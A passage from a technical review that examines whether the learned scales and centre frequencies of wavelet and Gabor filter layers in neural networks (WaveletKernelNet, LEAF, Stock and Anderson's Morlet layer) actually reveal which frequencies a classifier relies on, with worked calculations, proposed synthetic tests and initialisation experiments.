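| *Rational Gaussian wavelets and corresponding model driven neural networks* | Scale and translation of each wavelet; zeros and poles of the shared shape | Bell-curve factor, number of wavelets, zeros and poles | One coefficient per wavelet, from a joint fit |
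| LCWnet, Yamamoto and Maya | Frequency response of the mother wavelet | 64 scales, maximum frequency | Convolution, by way of the Fourier transform |
| Learned discrete filters, Wolter and colleagues | Filter entries | Filter length, halving at each level | Convolution, keeping every second output |
| Learned lifting, Bastidas Rodriguez and colleagues | Update and prediction networks | Even–odd split, number of levels | Convolution inside each lifting step |
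| *Parametric Scattering Networks* | Width, frequency, orientation and aspect ratio | Morlet shape, smoothing filter, order of operations | Convolution, once or twice in succession |

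## What the mathematics allows the parameters to show

A learned scale or translation is one number in a long calculation, and the rest of the calculation limits what we can infer from it. Some of these limits can be derived with algebra, without experiments.

### When a translation is a location

Suppose a convolutional layer swaps a filter h(k) for a copy shifted by u samples, h(k − u). The convolution formula then gives

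y_u(n) = Σₖ h(k − u)·x(n − k) = y(n − u)

Translating a filter by u samples delays its output by u samples, or advances it by u samples in software that skips the mirroring step of convolution. If a knock from a damaged bearing comes at sample 300, a filter with u = 0 responds around sample 300 and a filter with u = 5 around sample 305. If the knock comes at sample 700, they respond around samples 700 and 705. The second filter has u = 5 in both cases, so the value of u doesn't show when the knock happened.

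In *Wavelet Networks*, Romero, Tomczak and colleagues (2020) call this property translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. They add that convolution is the only linear operation with this property. An engineer who wants a linear first layer to treat a knock the same way whenever it occurs therefore has to use convolution, in which u cannot be the time of the knock.

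Some networks discard the delay too. A shift in time multiplies each frequency component by exp(−iωu), which has size one, so the total power of the filter's output does not change, apart from small effects at the ends of the recording. If the later layers receive only that power, ∂E/∂u is zero and u keeps its starting value throughout training. Khan and Yener's layer, LEAF and GREEN have no translation parameter, and this calculation suggests that they lose little by omitting it.

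Li and colleagues learn a translation, u, for each of their 100 filters. Their bearing turned 1,200 times a minute, and they cut the recording into consecutive windows of 1,000 samples, each about a fifth of a revolution. A knock could fall anywhere in a window, so there was no fixed position that u could represent.

The difference between two translations can matter more. If the next layer adds the outputs of two filters with u = 0 and u = 3, the sum is largest when the second filter's pattern comes three samples before the first's. But the next layer in WaveletKernelNet has five weights per filter, one for each of five successive samples, so it can itself add or cancel a delay of up to four samples. The interval to which the network responds therefore depends on both layers.

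By contrast, *Rational Gaussian wavelets and corresponding model driven neural networks* takes one coefficient per wavelet from each heartbeat, so u is a real location, provided that the heartbeats are aligned. The alignment has to be quite precise. If a signal is identical to the Morlet wavelet from the worked case, which has a scale of 20 samples, the coefficient is 1 when the two are aligned, −0.91 when the signal arrives half a cycle (12.6 samples) late, and 0.67 when it arrives a full cycle late. An oscillating wavelet therefore has several fairly good values of u, a cycle apart, and gradient descent may settle on whichever is closest to the starting value.

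In a short convolutional filter, translation can cut off part of the wavelet, so u also affects which frequencies pass. For example, a Morlet wavelet with a scale of 4 samples, in a 16-sample window centred on zero, has a response to a constant offset of about 1 per cent of its peak response when u = 0. When u = 6, the proportion is about 16 per cent, and the peak response is a third lower. This can lead training to change u even if the later layers use only power. The learned u still isn't a time in the recording, and the scale now indicates less accurately which frequencies the filter passes.

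### What later layers do with a frequency

A filter's scale determines which frequencies it passes, but not how the network uses them. The next layer can give the filter's output a weight of zero. In the worked gradient step, the scale's gradient was proportional to this weight, so if the weight is zero, the scale stays at its initial value. An unused filter can therefore have a plausible frequency only because an engineer chose it as the starting value.

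A filter that moved a long way in training is not necessarily important if the optimiser was Adam. Khan and Yener recommend Adam because plain gradient descent with a fixed step size changed large scales too slowly. Adam rescales the gradients, so a filter whose output is later weighted by 0.001 can move almost as fast as one weighted by 0.5, if its small gradients keep the same sign.

The later layers can also combine filters, and the combination may respond to frequencies that neither label suggests. Take two filters centred on 10 and 11 Hz, and suppose that the network measures the power of each output. Let each power response be a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 Hz:

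A(f) = exp(−(f − 10)²/8)

B(f) = exp(−(f − 11)²/8)

If the next layer gives A a weight of +1 and B a weight of −1, the response to a pure tone of frequency f is A(f) − B(f):

| Tone | 10 Hz filter | 11 Hz filter | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 Hz | 0.755 | 0.458 | +0.297 |
| 10 Hz | 1.000 | 0.882 | +0.118 |
| 10.5 Hz | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0 |
| 11 Hz | 0.882 | 1.000 | −0.118 |
| 12.5 Hz | 0.458 | 0.755 | −0.297 |

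The combination responds most strongly near 8.5 and 12.5 Hz, with opposite signs, and not at all at 10.5 Hz. An 8.5 Hz tone affects the network's output two and a half times as much as a 10 Hz tone of the same strength, even though someone who looked only at the two centre frequencies would conclude that the network relies on activity at 10 to 11 Hz.

The frequency at which the combination gives no response depends on the later weights. If the weights are +1 and −w, the two terms cancel at

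f = 10.5 − 4·ln w

With w = 1.13 this frequency is 10 Hz, the centre of the first filter. With w = 1.65 it is 8.5 Hz, where the original combination responded most. The scales are the same in all three networks.

A logarithm makes the labels even less informative. Many audio systems take the logarithm of band power before classifying, and here the difference between the two logarithms is

ln A(f) − ln B(f) = (10.5 − f)/4

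For a single tone, this varies linearly with frequency. The pair can therefore distinguish a 15 Hz tone from a 17 Hz tone, even though both are well above the two centres, unless the outputs are so weak that noise obscures them.

Filters can also combine before the network measures power. Two convolutional layers with no nonlinear step between them are equivalent to a single convolution whose filter is a weighted sum of shifted wavelets. In a network like WaveletKernelNet, that sum could include 100 wavelets with five weights each. The combined filter need not resemble a wavelet, even though every filter in the first layer is one.

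### Different parameters, the same predictions

Two networks can have different scales and make identical predictions. In the simplest case, two filters swap places, along with the weights applied to their outputs, and the network computes exactly the same thing. A layer of 40 filters has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ such equivalent orders. Reordering does not distort a comparison between two runs as long as each filter is matched with its counterpart, as Zhang and colleagues do when they compare trained filters with the originals, rather than by position in the list.

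Correlated frequency bands are a more serious problem. Suppose that in every training recording the power at 20 Hz is exactly twice the power at 10 Hz. A network that multiplies the 10 Hz power by 3 then gives the same scores as one that multiplies the 20 Hz power by 1.5, so accuracy on the training data cannot distinguish them. Their scores would differ on a recording with a different ratio.

Machine faults are close to an extreme case of this. Li and colleagues describe the main sign of a bearing or gear fault as periodic impulses. An ideal impulse is a single high sample surrounded by zeros, and contains all frequencies equally. Convolving it with a wavelet returns a copy of the wavelet, which has the same energy at every scale, so without noise every scale would detect the impulse equally well. Real fault impulses make the machine ring at particular frequencies, so fewer scales detect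 them well. But to the extent that they resemble ideal impulses, the best scale is the one at which the background noise is weakest, so the learned scale reflects the noise rather than the fault.

Overlapping filters create a similar freedom, and it applies to almost any signal. Suppose the earlier pair is joined by a third filter, centred on 10.5 Hz and also with a standard deviation of 2 Hz. At any frequency, the average of the 10 and 11 Hz power responses differs from the new filter's response by at most about 3 per cent of its peak. A network that gives the middle filter a weight of 1 and its neighbours 0 is almost interchangeable with one that gives each neighbour ½ and the middle filter 0. The combined response would also be nearly the same if the middle filter had a weight of −1 and each neighbour a weight of 1, so even the sign of a filter's contribution may be arbitrary.

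The same difficulty affects the joint fit in *Rational Gaussian wavelets and corresponding model driven neural networks*. Its coefficients are unique as long as no two wavelets share both scale and translation. But the paper's error bound contains a condition number, which measures how much small changes in the signal can be magnified in the coefficients. For two wavelets of unit energy with an inner product of r, it is (1 + r)/(1 − r), or 3 for r = 0.5 and 199 for r = 0.99. At r = 0.99, two signals that differ by 14 per cent in amplitude can have coefficients of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so coefficients fitted to noisy heartbeats can be unreliable to interpret even when they are unique.

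These effects should be much stronger in a large filter bank than in a small one. Suppose the signals lie between 1 and 40 Hz and every filter's power response again has a standard deviation of 2 Hz. Three filters at 10, 20 and 30 Hz barely overlap. Moving the middle filter from 20 to 23 Hz cuts the bank's response to a 20 Hz tone from 1 to 0.32, and no other filter makes up for the loss. If the classes differ at 20 Hz, the error rises and gradient descent tends to move the filter back.

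Suppose a layer has 40 filters, centred at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 Hz. If the 20 Hz filter moves to 23 Hz, the filters at 19 and 21 Hz still each respond to a 20 Hz tone at 88 per cent of their peak, and later layers can adjust their weights to make up the difference. The error hardly changes, so training does little to move the filter back. Because the starting filters already cover the whole range, a successful network may not need to move them at all.

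How far the later weights can vary without much changing the combined frequency response can be estimated from the overlaps between the filters' responses. With 40 filters, there are 40 independent ways to vary the weights, and the eigenvalues of the table of overlaps rank them by how much they change the combined response. Only about 14 have more than 1 per cent of the effect of the strongest, measured as energy, so the other 26 change the response very little. For the bank of three, all three have effects of practically the same size. A Morlet bank, whose filters widen with frequency, would behave like the bank of 40 if it had 40 filters spaced by equal ratios from 1 to 40 Hz, because neighbouring filters would overlap by about 90 per cent.

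The learned scales of a small bank should therefore be more informative about the task, but they can mislead in a different way. Suppose the useful signal consists of equally strong tones at 9 and 12 Hz, and only one filter is available. The filter collects a total power of 1.32 when centred on 9 Hz and 1.51, its maximum, when centred on 10.5 Hz. Training that rewards total power will leave the filter at 10.5 Hz, where the signal has no power.

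### When a scale does not mean a frequency

All this assumes that each filter really is a bandpass filter centred on its nominal frequency. The formula that Khan and Yener print for the Mexican hat shows how much can depend on a small slip. Apart from a constant, it is (t²/s² − 1)·exp(−t²/s²), and its frequency response, ignoring sign, is proportional to

s · (½ + ω²s²/4) · exp(−ω²s²/4)

The factors after s equal 0.5 at zero frequency and peak at 0.607 when ωs = √2, which gives the ratio of 82 per cent mentioned earlier. The proper Mexican hat has exp(−t²/2s²) instead, so its response is proportional to s³ω²·exp(−ω²s²/2), which is zero at zero frequency and also peaks at ωs = √2.

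The slip therefore leaves the peak frequency for a given scale unchanged, so someone who converts scales to peak frequencies might not notice it. But the two filters pass very different ranges. With a peak at 10 Hz, the proper Mexican hat gives at least half its peak response from 4.8 to 16.4 Hz, while the printed version does so from 0 to 20.9 Hz. If only one class of recordings had a slow drift, a network could use the printed version's "10 Hz" filter to tell the classes apart without using any 10 Hz activity.

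This finding applies to the printed formula and may not apply to the experiments, which ran on separately released code. Several details suggest a slip in the write-up. Khan and Yener state the zero-mean condition and say that their wavelet meets it. They describe the wavelet as the second derivative of a Gaussian, which is true of the proper form but not of the printed one. The constant in front gives the wavelet unit energy only if the exponent has the missing factor of 2; without it, the energy is 0.65. They also say that the frequency responses of filters trained on speech resembled the triangular filters common in speech recognition, which fall to zero on both sides. However, the printed gradient contains the same slip, so it is more than a misprint in one line. The networks were built in TensorFlow, which can calculate gradients automatically, so the printed gradient may not have been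 used in training. Checking the code is the only way to tell which form the experiments used.

Subtracting the mean from each recording would reduce this problem. Haptics, a dataset of touch-sensor recordings in the same paper, comes with this already done. This step removes constant offsets but leaves slow changes within a recording, which the printed filter would still pass.

A filter can have zero mean and still have no meaningful scale. The sum of a 10 Hz and a 30 Hz Morlet wavelet has practically zero mean but two passbands, so no single frequency describes it. Zhang and colleagues note that checking a trained filter's response at zero frequency can only rule it out as a wavelet, since a small response does not show that it is one. They therefore also fit the closest Morlet wavelet to each filter and measure the remaining difference. A layer that learns only the scale of a correctly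 written Morlet passes both tests automatically, as long as the filter is long enough and the scale is large enough for the wavelet to be sampled accurately.

### The architecture and its trained values

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between the meaning of an architecture, which they call generic algorithmic interpretability, and the meaning of its trained values, which they call specific algorithmic interpretability. One of their examples of the generic kind is a network that rebuilds its input from a few entries in a learned dictionary. The network can still be described as sparse coding after training, but that description does not explain what the dictionary contains.

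When training leaves a network with only the generic kind, they call this an algorithmic alignment gap. To remedy it, they start from parameters that compute a scattering transform exactly, then penalise how far training moves them. They also prove a bound on how much worse the network can do on new data than on its training data. The bound grows in proportion to the distance allowed and shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, so staying close to the starting parameters also has a statistical advantage.

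Their networks have between 112,000 and 2.74 million parameters, and training can alter every entry of every filter. A filter can therefore stop being a wavelet, and a later section reports how far their filters drifted. A filter with a learned scale always remains a wavelet, because every permitted scale gives another member of the same family. Each filter's scale therefore has a specific interpretation, with s = 20 and s = 10 corresponding to different, known frequency bands. The scales don't show how the classifier uses those bands, because that depends on the ordinary weights in later layers.

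The remedy also limits what the parameters can show about the task. If parameters keep their meaning because they have stayed near their starting values, their trained values mostly reflect what the designer chose. That suits Zhang and colleagues, who want to know what their network computes, but it does not support Khan and Yener's claim that trained scales reveal which frequencies matter, which requires the values to depend on the data.

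Designers of wavelet layers can reasonably reply to much of this that no first layer could reveal a whole decision, and that theirs at least guarantees what each filter passes on, which free weights do not. Khan and Yener cite earlier work in which training adjusted every point of a speech filter independently and produced filters that were distorted, hard to interpret and sometimes unstable. Li and colleagues plot filters before and after training and find that some of those with free weights look noisy, while the wavelets keep their shape.

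Learned scales are most useful for showing which frequencies a classifier can barely use. A Morlet filter of any scale responds about 270,000 times less strongly to twice its centre frequency than to the centre frequency itself. If the highest filter in a bank is centred on 20 Hz, and the signal has no other route into the network, activity at 40 Hz can play practically no part in the decision. This holds however the filters are ordered, however much they overlap and whatever weights the later layers apply, because those layers cannot recover what no filter let through.

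Free filters allow the same kind of conclusion, since a trained filter's weights determine its frequency response. But a free filter may pass a little of every frequency and so exclude nothing, whereas a wavelet layer ensures before training that each response is simple. How much the whole bank excludes depends on its coverage. Three narrow filters exclude most of the spectrum, while forty filters spread from 1 to 40 Hz exclude nothing in that range, even if the scale of each is known precisely.

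## Tests on synthetic signals with known content

Researchers who make their own signals know which frequencies the signals contain and which ones separate the classes. They can check a trained network's scales against the right answer, which nobody can do with a recording of a real bearing or brain. Khan and Yener rely mainly on one such experiment to support their claim that trained scales reveal the important frequencies.

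### Three frequencies in opposite orders

Each of the artificial signals contains three frequencies, one after another. The frequency rises in one class and falls in the other. A plot of how much of each frequency a signal contains looks the same for both classes, so a classifier has to use timing as well as frequency.

Khan and Yener trained two networks on these signals. One was an ordinary four-layer convolutional network with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring outputs. The other replaced the first layer with a wavelet layer and had the same number of parameters. Both processed four signals per training step. The wavelet network learned much faster, reached a lower error on validation data and separated the test signals almost perfectly.

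They also tracked the scales during training and report that these converged to the true frequencies from several random initialisations. This is encouraging because the training error depended only on the class labels and did not directly reward a filter for matching a frequency in the signal.

The text does not state the three frequencies, the noise level, the number of filters, the number of initialisations or how closely the learned scales matched the tones. The number of filters matters because Khan and Yener recommend drawing one starting scale from each bin of the frequency range. With three filters and three well-spread tones, each filter could start in the same third of the range as its tone, and training would need to change its scale only slightly.

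How close the learned scales came to the known frequencies also depends on how the scales are converted to hertz. The two conversion rules described earlier differ by about 11 per cent for a Mexican hat wavelet, and Khan and Yener do not say how they converted the scales here.

### What the scales leave out

Both classes contain all three frequencies, so even a perfect list of scales would show only which frequencies are present, not the order that separates the classes. The later layers must detect that order. Reversing the sign of the final layer's output would make the network misclassify nearly every signal, even though the scales would be unchanged.

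The network may not need all three frequencies. If the later layers preserve timing, the low frequency is enough, because it comes early in one class and late in the other. The middle frequency comes second in both classes, so its position helps only in combination with one of the others. If all three scales converged, the network may have used all three frequencies, or the scales may just have matched the frequencies present in the signal. Removing one filter at a time would have helped to decide between these explanations.

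Near-perfect classification also does not confirm that the scales were right. Suppose the tones are 5, 10 and 20 Hz, all equally strong, and the network has a single Mexican hat filter that peaks at 30 Hz. The filter responds to the three tones at 7, 27 and 77 per cent of its peak response, so its output grows through a rising signal and shrinks through a falling one. This difference is enough to classify every noiseless signal correctly, although none of them contains a 30 Hz tone.

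The data also had no frequency that was plainly irrelevant. An equally strong tone unrelated to the class would have shown whether the scales follow useful frequencies or any frequencies present in the signal. Khan and Yener observe convergence to the frequencies of the signal components and infer from this that the layer can uncover the relevant frequencies. *TFN* (2022), which presents a network for diagnosing machine faults, makes a similar inference when it judges learned filters by their agreement with the dataset's spectrum.

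Learned filters can match the content of a signal even when the network does not classify anything. *Learning Sparse Wavelet Representations* (2018) trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its own input, on data that included artificial signals built from simple periodic waves. The autoencoder learned different wavelets for different kinds of data.

### A strong tone that carries no information

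Stock and Anderson (2022), in *Trainable Wavelet Neural Network for Non-Stationary Signals*, included an irrelevant frequency. Their first layer consists of complex Morlet wavelets, each with its own frequency and width, and passes on the size of each filter's output. They tested it on signals of the form

y(t) = sin(2π·9t + φ₀) + 0.499 · exp(−(t − μ)²/2σ²) · sin(2πft + φ₁) + noise

The first term is a 9 Hz background in both classes. The second is an event at f = 5 Hz in class A and f = 15 Hz in class B. Both phases and the event's peak time μ are random. The noise is normally distributed, but Stock and Anderson do not give its strength. Each signal lasts 0.8 seconds, or 205 samples, and there were 240 signals for training and 60 for testing.

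The background is about twice as strong as the event even at the event's peak, so a filter that followed the strongest component would move to 9 Hz. The events are also less brief than Stock and Anderson suggest by calling them localised in time. The events' σ is 0.8, and if this is in seconds, it equals the length of the whole recording. An event centred in the middle would still have 88 per cent of its peak strength at both ends.

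The network had two filters, starting at 8 and 12 Hz, and a linear output layer. Each filter's width was fixed so that its frequency response had a standard deviation of a tenth of its centre frequency. After 60 epochs (passes through the training data), the first filter had moved to about 5 Hz, and the network classified 98 per cent of signals correctly. The second filter approached 15 Hz only after 480 epochs, when test accuracy reached 100 per cent. Stock and Anderson plot the two frequencies but give no figure for the recovery error.

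This is better evidence than the three-frequency experiment that a learned frequency can depend on which part of a signal is informative rather than which part is strongest. The first filter started 1 Hz from the background frequency and 3 Hz from the event frequency. Ignoring edge effects, it initially responded to the background at 46 per cent of its peak response and to the event at less than 0.1 per cent, yet it moved away from the background.

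The second filter shows that the frequencies learned by an accurate network can be misleading. The classifier did well for hundreds of epochs while this filter was still short of its target frequency. One filter was enough because every signal without a 5 Hz event has a 15 Hz event. The second filter's frequency probably kept changing because the training error, cross-entropy, continues to fall as the network assigns higher probability to correct answers.

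However, the background tone was fairly easy to ignore, because it had the same strength in every recording and the network subtracts each output's average after the wavelet layer. A tone whose strength varied at random would have interfered more. Stock and Anderson also report only one pair of starting frequencies, and it was a favorable one. The two filters started on opposite sides of the background frequency, each on the same side as the event it eventually matched.

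For comparison, an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 10 units scored 45 per cent on noisy test signals, no better than guessing. This supports using wavelets to classify these signals, but does not show whether the frequencies explain the decisions.

### From synthetic events to gravity waves

Stock and Anderson then used the layer to find atmospheric gravity waves, ripples that form as gravity and buoyancy restore the air's density after a disturbance. Unlike with the synthetic signals, nobody knew the right frequencies in advance. The researchers cut satellite images into rows and columns of 128 pixels, treated each as a signal, and trained the network to label it as wave or cloud. They used 165,376 slices for training and 33,792 from separate animations for testing.

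The network had a hidden layer of five units and 20 filters, initially spaced evenly from 1.5 to 25 Hz. Its accuracy over 10 runs averaged 81.7 per cent, with a spread of 3.0 points. A similar network with 20 fixed wavelets, spaced the same way, averaged 80.6 per cent, with a spread of 1.1 points. Learning the frequencies may therefore have done little to improve accuracy.

In Stock and Anderson's best run, which reached 88.3 per cent, several filters converged to nearly the same frequencies, at 2.4, 13.2 and 29.5 Hz. The training procedure allows no frequency above 30 Hz, so this limit may have influenced where the filters near 29.5 Hz ended up.

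Most of the filters between 1.5 and 7 Hz stayed close to their initial frequencies. Stock and Anderson speculate that these frequencies are representative of the data. But the later layers may have made little use of these filters, or the filters may have been too narrow to detect more useful frequencies nearby. A 2 Hz filter in this design has a nominal standard deviation of 0.2 Hz, while neighbouring filters started 1.2 Hz apart.

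The learned frequencies are also hard to interpret because their values in hertz depend on an assumed number of pixels per second. The animations differ in zoom, so one learned frequency can correspond to waves of different lengths in different images. Stock and Anderson suggest using separate explanation methods to find which wavelet parameters are most useful for a prediction.

### Newer designs

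Papers on some newer designs make similar claims but include no classification test with a known answer. *Rational Gaussian wavelets and corresponding model driven neural networks* includes an artificial signal made of different sinusoids in successive intervals, but uses it only to compare two fixed wavelets, a Morlet and a Mexican hat. All its classification data are real heartbeats. Yamamoto and Maya tested their learned mother wavelet on speech and machine sounds, for which nobody knows the correct wavelet shape.

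Huang, Sun and Hu (2026), in *Frequency Selective Neural Networks as a Foundation Architecture for Time Series Learning*, make an especially strong claim. They write that the learned centre frequencies show "exactly which physiological or mechanical rhythms the network is focusing on". Their filters are not strictly wavelets, but they too have a learned centre frequency ω and a learned parameter α that controls the width:

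H(ν) = 1/(1 + 2|α|(ν − ω)²)

Huang and colleagues tested the network on ten public datasets and a large collection of heart recordings. In the heart data they found filters below 5 Hz and filters at 10 to 25 Hz. They link the lower ones to the P wave and the T wave (a bump after the main spike), and the higher ones to the main spike. The match is plausible, but a real heartbeat contains these frequencies whether or not the classifier uses them.

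This design especially needs a synthetic test because ω does not determine which frequencies a filter passes. The layer also multiplies the signal by a free weight at every frequency. For example, if the sampling rate is 250 Hz, ω corresponds to 10 Hz and α is 1,250, H falls to 1/2 at 15 Hz and to 1/26 at 35 Hz. If the free weight at 35 Hz is 26 times the weight at 10 Hz, the filter passes both frequencies equally, but ω still labels it as a 10 Hz filter.

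*CENDRe* (2026), a recent paper on explanation, creates synthetic data with known frequency bands by adding five sinusoids from one of three bands (70–75, 125–130 or 170–175 Hz) to a base signal. In three of its six datasets, each class has its own band and no other peaks are added. These three datasets could test whether a wavelet layer can find an informative band, but not whether it avoids an uninformative one.

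### A stricter test

A test that separates presence from use needs only three tones. Suppose each recording lasts four seconds at 250 samples per second and contains tones at 10, 20 and 35 Hz with random phases. Each tone is either strong, with an amplitude of 1, or weak, with an amplitude of 0.5:

- The 10 Hz tone is informative: strong in class A and weak in class B.
- The 20 Hz tone is a distractor: strong in a random half of each class.
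- The 35 Hz tone is a substitute: it has the same strength as the 10 Hz tone in 90 per cent of recordings, or in all of them in a second version.

With equal numbers of recordings in each class, all three tones have the same average power, so strength alone would not favor a filter at 10 Hz over one at 20 Hz. Adding white noise with a standard deviation of 1 would make the task realistic but still solvable. In the output of a Morlet filter at 10 Hz, a weak tone would have about four times the noise power, and a strong tone about 18 times.

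The second version is the more revealing one, because the training data cannot determine which of the two useful tones a network relies on. Ablation can. For each test recording, a coin toss decides whether one of the tones is strong or weak, while the other tones stay as they were. This keeps the tone within its usual range, which deleting it would not. Three networks could all have filters at exactly 10, 20 and 35 Hz and, apart from errors due to noise, give these accuracies:

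| What the later layers use | 10 Hz randomised | 20 Hz randomised | 35 Hz randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz only | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 35 Hz only | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Both equally | 75% | 100% | 75% |

In the last row, half the coin tosses change nothing, and the other half make the two tones indicate different classes, so the network can do no better than chance on those signals.

The reference answer for which features a network uses has to come from ablation, because the way the signals were generated determines only which features are informative. *CENDRe* warns that synthetic benchmarks are useful only when how the data were generated strongly predicts the model's behaviour. It predicts that, with several channels, a convolutional network will learn local shapes left by the base signal instead of the intended bands.

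The test also needs many starting values. Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2022) explain in *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent* that gradient descent often cannot find the frequency of a sinusoid because the error has many local minima. Tuning a filter to a single tone is a different problem, but the starting value matters there too. A Morlet filter that starts at 20 Hz responds to a 10 Hz tone at 4 per cent of its peak response, while one that starts at 5 Hz responds at about four millionths of its peak, because Morlet filters are narrower at low frequencies. The starting values should therefore lie on both sides of each tone.

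*EEGminer* (Ludwig, Bakas and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by starting every filter at 23 Hz with a bandwidth of 44 Hz, so that each responds to all the frequencies of interest. A filter that ends at 10 Hz must then have moved there during training. A Morlet layer with one scale per filter cannot start that wide, so it would need perhaps a hundred random starts, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 100 Hz.

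The results would have to beat chance. If recovery means ending within 5 per cent of 10 Hz, a random filter has a 2.6 per cent chance of meeting the criterion before any training. The chance that at least one filter does so is 7.5 per cent in a bank of three and about 65 per cent in a bank of 40. One filter at the right frequency would therefore mean little in a large bank, so researchers should report where all the filters ended up.

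The test would be worth running with one, three and 40 filters. A single filter can settle on only one of the tones. Three filters can cover all of them, so a filter that settles at 20 Hz would be a false positive. Forty would show whether the scales are still informative in a bank as large as those in LEAF or WaveletKernelNet. Khan and Yener's claim would pass if filters consistently moved towards the informative tones and not towards the distractor. To support the narrower claim about what one network uses, the scales would also have to predict that network's ablation results.

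The two published experiments meet some of these conditions:

| Condition | Khan and Yener | Stock and Anderson |
|---|---|---|
| Known informative frequency | Partly: known frequencies, but the class depends on their order | Yes: 5 and 15 Hz |
| Equally strong distractor | No | Yes: 9 Hz, stronger than the events but constant |
| Correlated substitute | Not by design, though different frequencies can reveal the same order | Not by design, though either event reveals the class |
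| Many starts | "Several", with no number given | One reported |
| Ablation as reference | No | No |

The synthetic test in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (2021) also has a known answer, but it extracts a wavelet from an already trained network, so it belongs with the behavioural tests in a later section.

Stock and Anderson could easily have added an ablation test at epoch 60, when their network was already 98 per cent accurate, by replacing the second filter's output with its average and counting the errors.

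## Experiments that change the starting values

On synthetic signals, the scales that Khan and Yener trained converged to the same frequencies from several random starts. Researchers can also check for convergence on real recordings, even though nobody knows the right frequencies for them. If the task determines the learned values, networks that start with different filter banks should end with similar filters. If each network ends close to where it began, its learned values mostly reflect the starting values the designer chose.

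A bank can also move far during training and still end at values that depend on where it started. A full test therefore needs to measure both how far each bank moved and how far apart the banks are at the end. Most of the studies below give numbers only for how far the banks moved.

### Four starts and two tasks

In *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn*, Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) tested LEAF in this way, using 40 Gabor filters on two tasks: detecting speech in noisy recordings and identifying 397 species of bird. They expected the tasks to shape the filters differently because most of the energy in speech lies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz, whereas birds call at roughly 800 to 8,000 Hz.

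Each network started from one of four filter banks. The mel bank, the usual choice in audio, spaces its filters evenly in perceived pitch, so they are narrower and closer together at low frequencies. The Bark bank follows a similar scale, also based on human hearing. The linear bank has equal spacing and equal widths. Anderson and colleagues intended the random bank to be a poor starting point. They drew its centre frequencies at random, sorted them and made each filter wide enough to overlap its neighbours.

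Anyone who treated these filter banks as explanations would draw very different conclusions from each. In a mel bank of 40 filters that reaches 8,000 Hz, about a third of the filters lie below 1,000 Hz, compared with about an eighth in a linear bank of the same size and range. The twentieth filter is near 1,700 Hz in the mel bank and near 3,900 Hz in the linear one.

To measure movement, Anderson and colleagues treat a filter's frequency response as a probability distribution, P before training and Q after it, and calculate the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two:

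M = (P + Q)/2

D(P, Q) = √( ½·Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½·Σ Q·log₂(Q/M) )

The sums run over all frequencies. The distance is 0 if the two responses are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For a bell-shaped response that keeps its width and shifts a little, the distance is about the shift divided by the filter's width at half height. The same shift therefore gives a larger distance for a narrower filter. A 15 Hz shift gives 0.3 for a filter 50 Hz wide and 0.03 for one 450 Hz wide, which are roughly the widths at the bottom and top of the mel bank.

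The table gives the mean distance between the filters at the end of training and their starting values. For speech, it also gives the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random moment of speech higher than a random moment without speech. The fixed versions kept the starting filters but still trained the loudness normalisation, LEAF's last stage.

| Start | Movement, speech | AUC, fixed filters | AUC, learned filters | Movement, birds | Accuracy, fixed filters | Accuracy, learned filters |
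|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.07 | 0.839 | 0.858 | 0.43 | 71.6% | 73.4% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.30 | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.22 | 71.4% | 71.8% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.765 | 0.759 | 0.51 | 68.1% | 71.5% |

The filters in the linear bank start about 200 Hz apart and about 200 Hz wide. If only their centres moved, a distance of 0.07 would be a shift of about 14 Hz. Even the 0.43 for birds would be a shift of about 90 Hz, less than half the gap between neighbouring filters.

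On the speech task, the filters moved too little for the different banks to converge. The Jensen-Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, so two filters that start with no overlap, at a distance of 1, and then move by 0.07 and 0.13 must end at least 0.80 apart. The twentieth filters of the linear and mel banks are such a pair if they moved by the average amounts. On the bird task, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.35, which is weaker evidence against convergence. But Anderson and colleagues also plot the trained banks, and the mel, Bark and linear layouts are still recognisable. The random bank changed its overall shape on the bird task and became more like the linear one, which was the best starting layout for that task. This is the clearest sign in the experiment that training can move a bank towards a better layout.

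Training the filters usually helped, but the choice of starting values mattered about as much. A linear bank with untrained filters scored 71.6 per cent on birds, the same as the trained Bark bank and 0.2 points below the trained mel bank. On speech, its AUC of 0.839 was practically equal to the trained mel bank's. Large movements did not guarantee good results. The random bank moved furthest on speech but ranked last, with an AUC slightly lower than before its filters were trained, although its F1 score rose from 0.802 to 0.807.

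On speech, a log-mel spectrogram with no learned parameters reached an AUC of 0.881, higher than every version of LEAF. Anderson and colleagues write that LEAF with fixed filters beat this baseline for every initialization except the random one. This is true of their bird results, but on speech the baseline beat all four fixed filter banks on both measures.

The random start is weaker evidence than the other three because Anderson and colleagues used the same seed in all the relevant experiments, so the results come from a single draw. Another draw might have done better on speech, or might not have drifted towards a linear layout on birds.

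### Where LEAF's gains came from

Zeghidour and colleagues had already noticed that LEAF's centre frequencies stayed close to their mel starting values after training on a large collection of everyday sounds. They differed mainly at the ends of the range. The lowest filter, for example, settled near 60 Hz, compared with 100 Hz in the mel bank. Filters that started in order of frequency also tended to stay in order. The team concluded that the mel scale is a strong starting point.

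LEAF nevertheless beat a fixed mel bank, averaging 76.9 per cent accuracy over eight tasks compared with 73.9. Most of the gain seems to come from the loudness normalisation. Replacing the usual logarithm with a trained normalisation raised the average to 76.4 per cent with fixed mel filters, while learning the filters and the smoothing but keeping the logarithm raised it only to 74.6. When Zeghidour and colleagues gave the learned and fixed banks the same standard normalisation, both averaged 76.4. With LEAF's own normalisation, which has more learned settings, the learned filters led by 0.9 points, about the margin of error.

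*What is Learnt by the LEArnable Front-end (LEAF)?* compares each part of LEAF before and after training on three speech tasks. From a mel start, neither the centre frequencies nor the widths of the 40 filters changed appreciably, and nor did the smoothing. Only the normalisation did. The study also trained the parts separately, three times each, with these accuracies:

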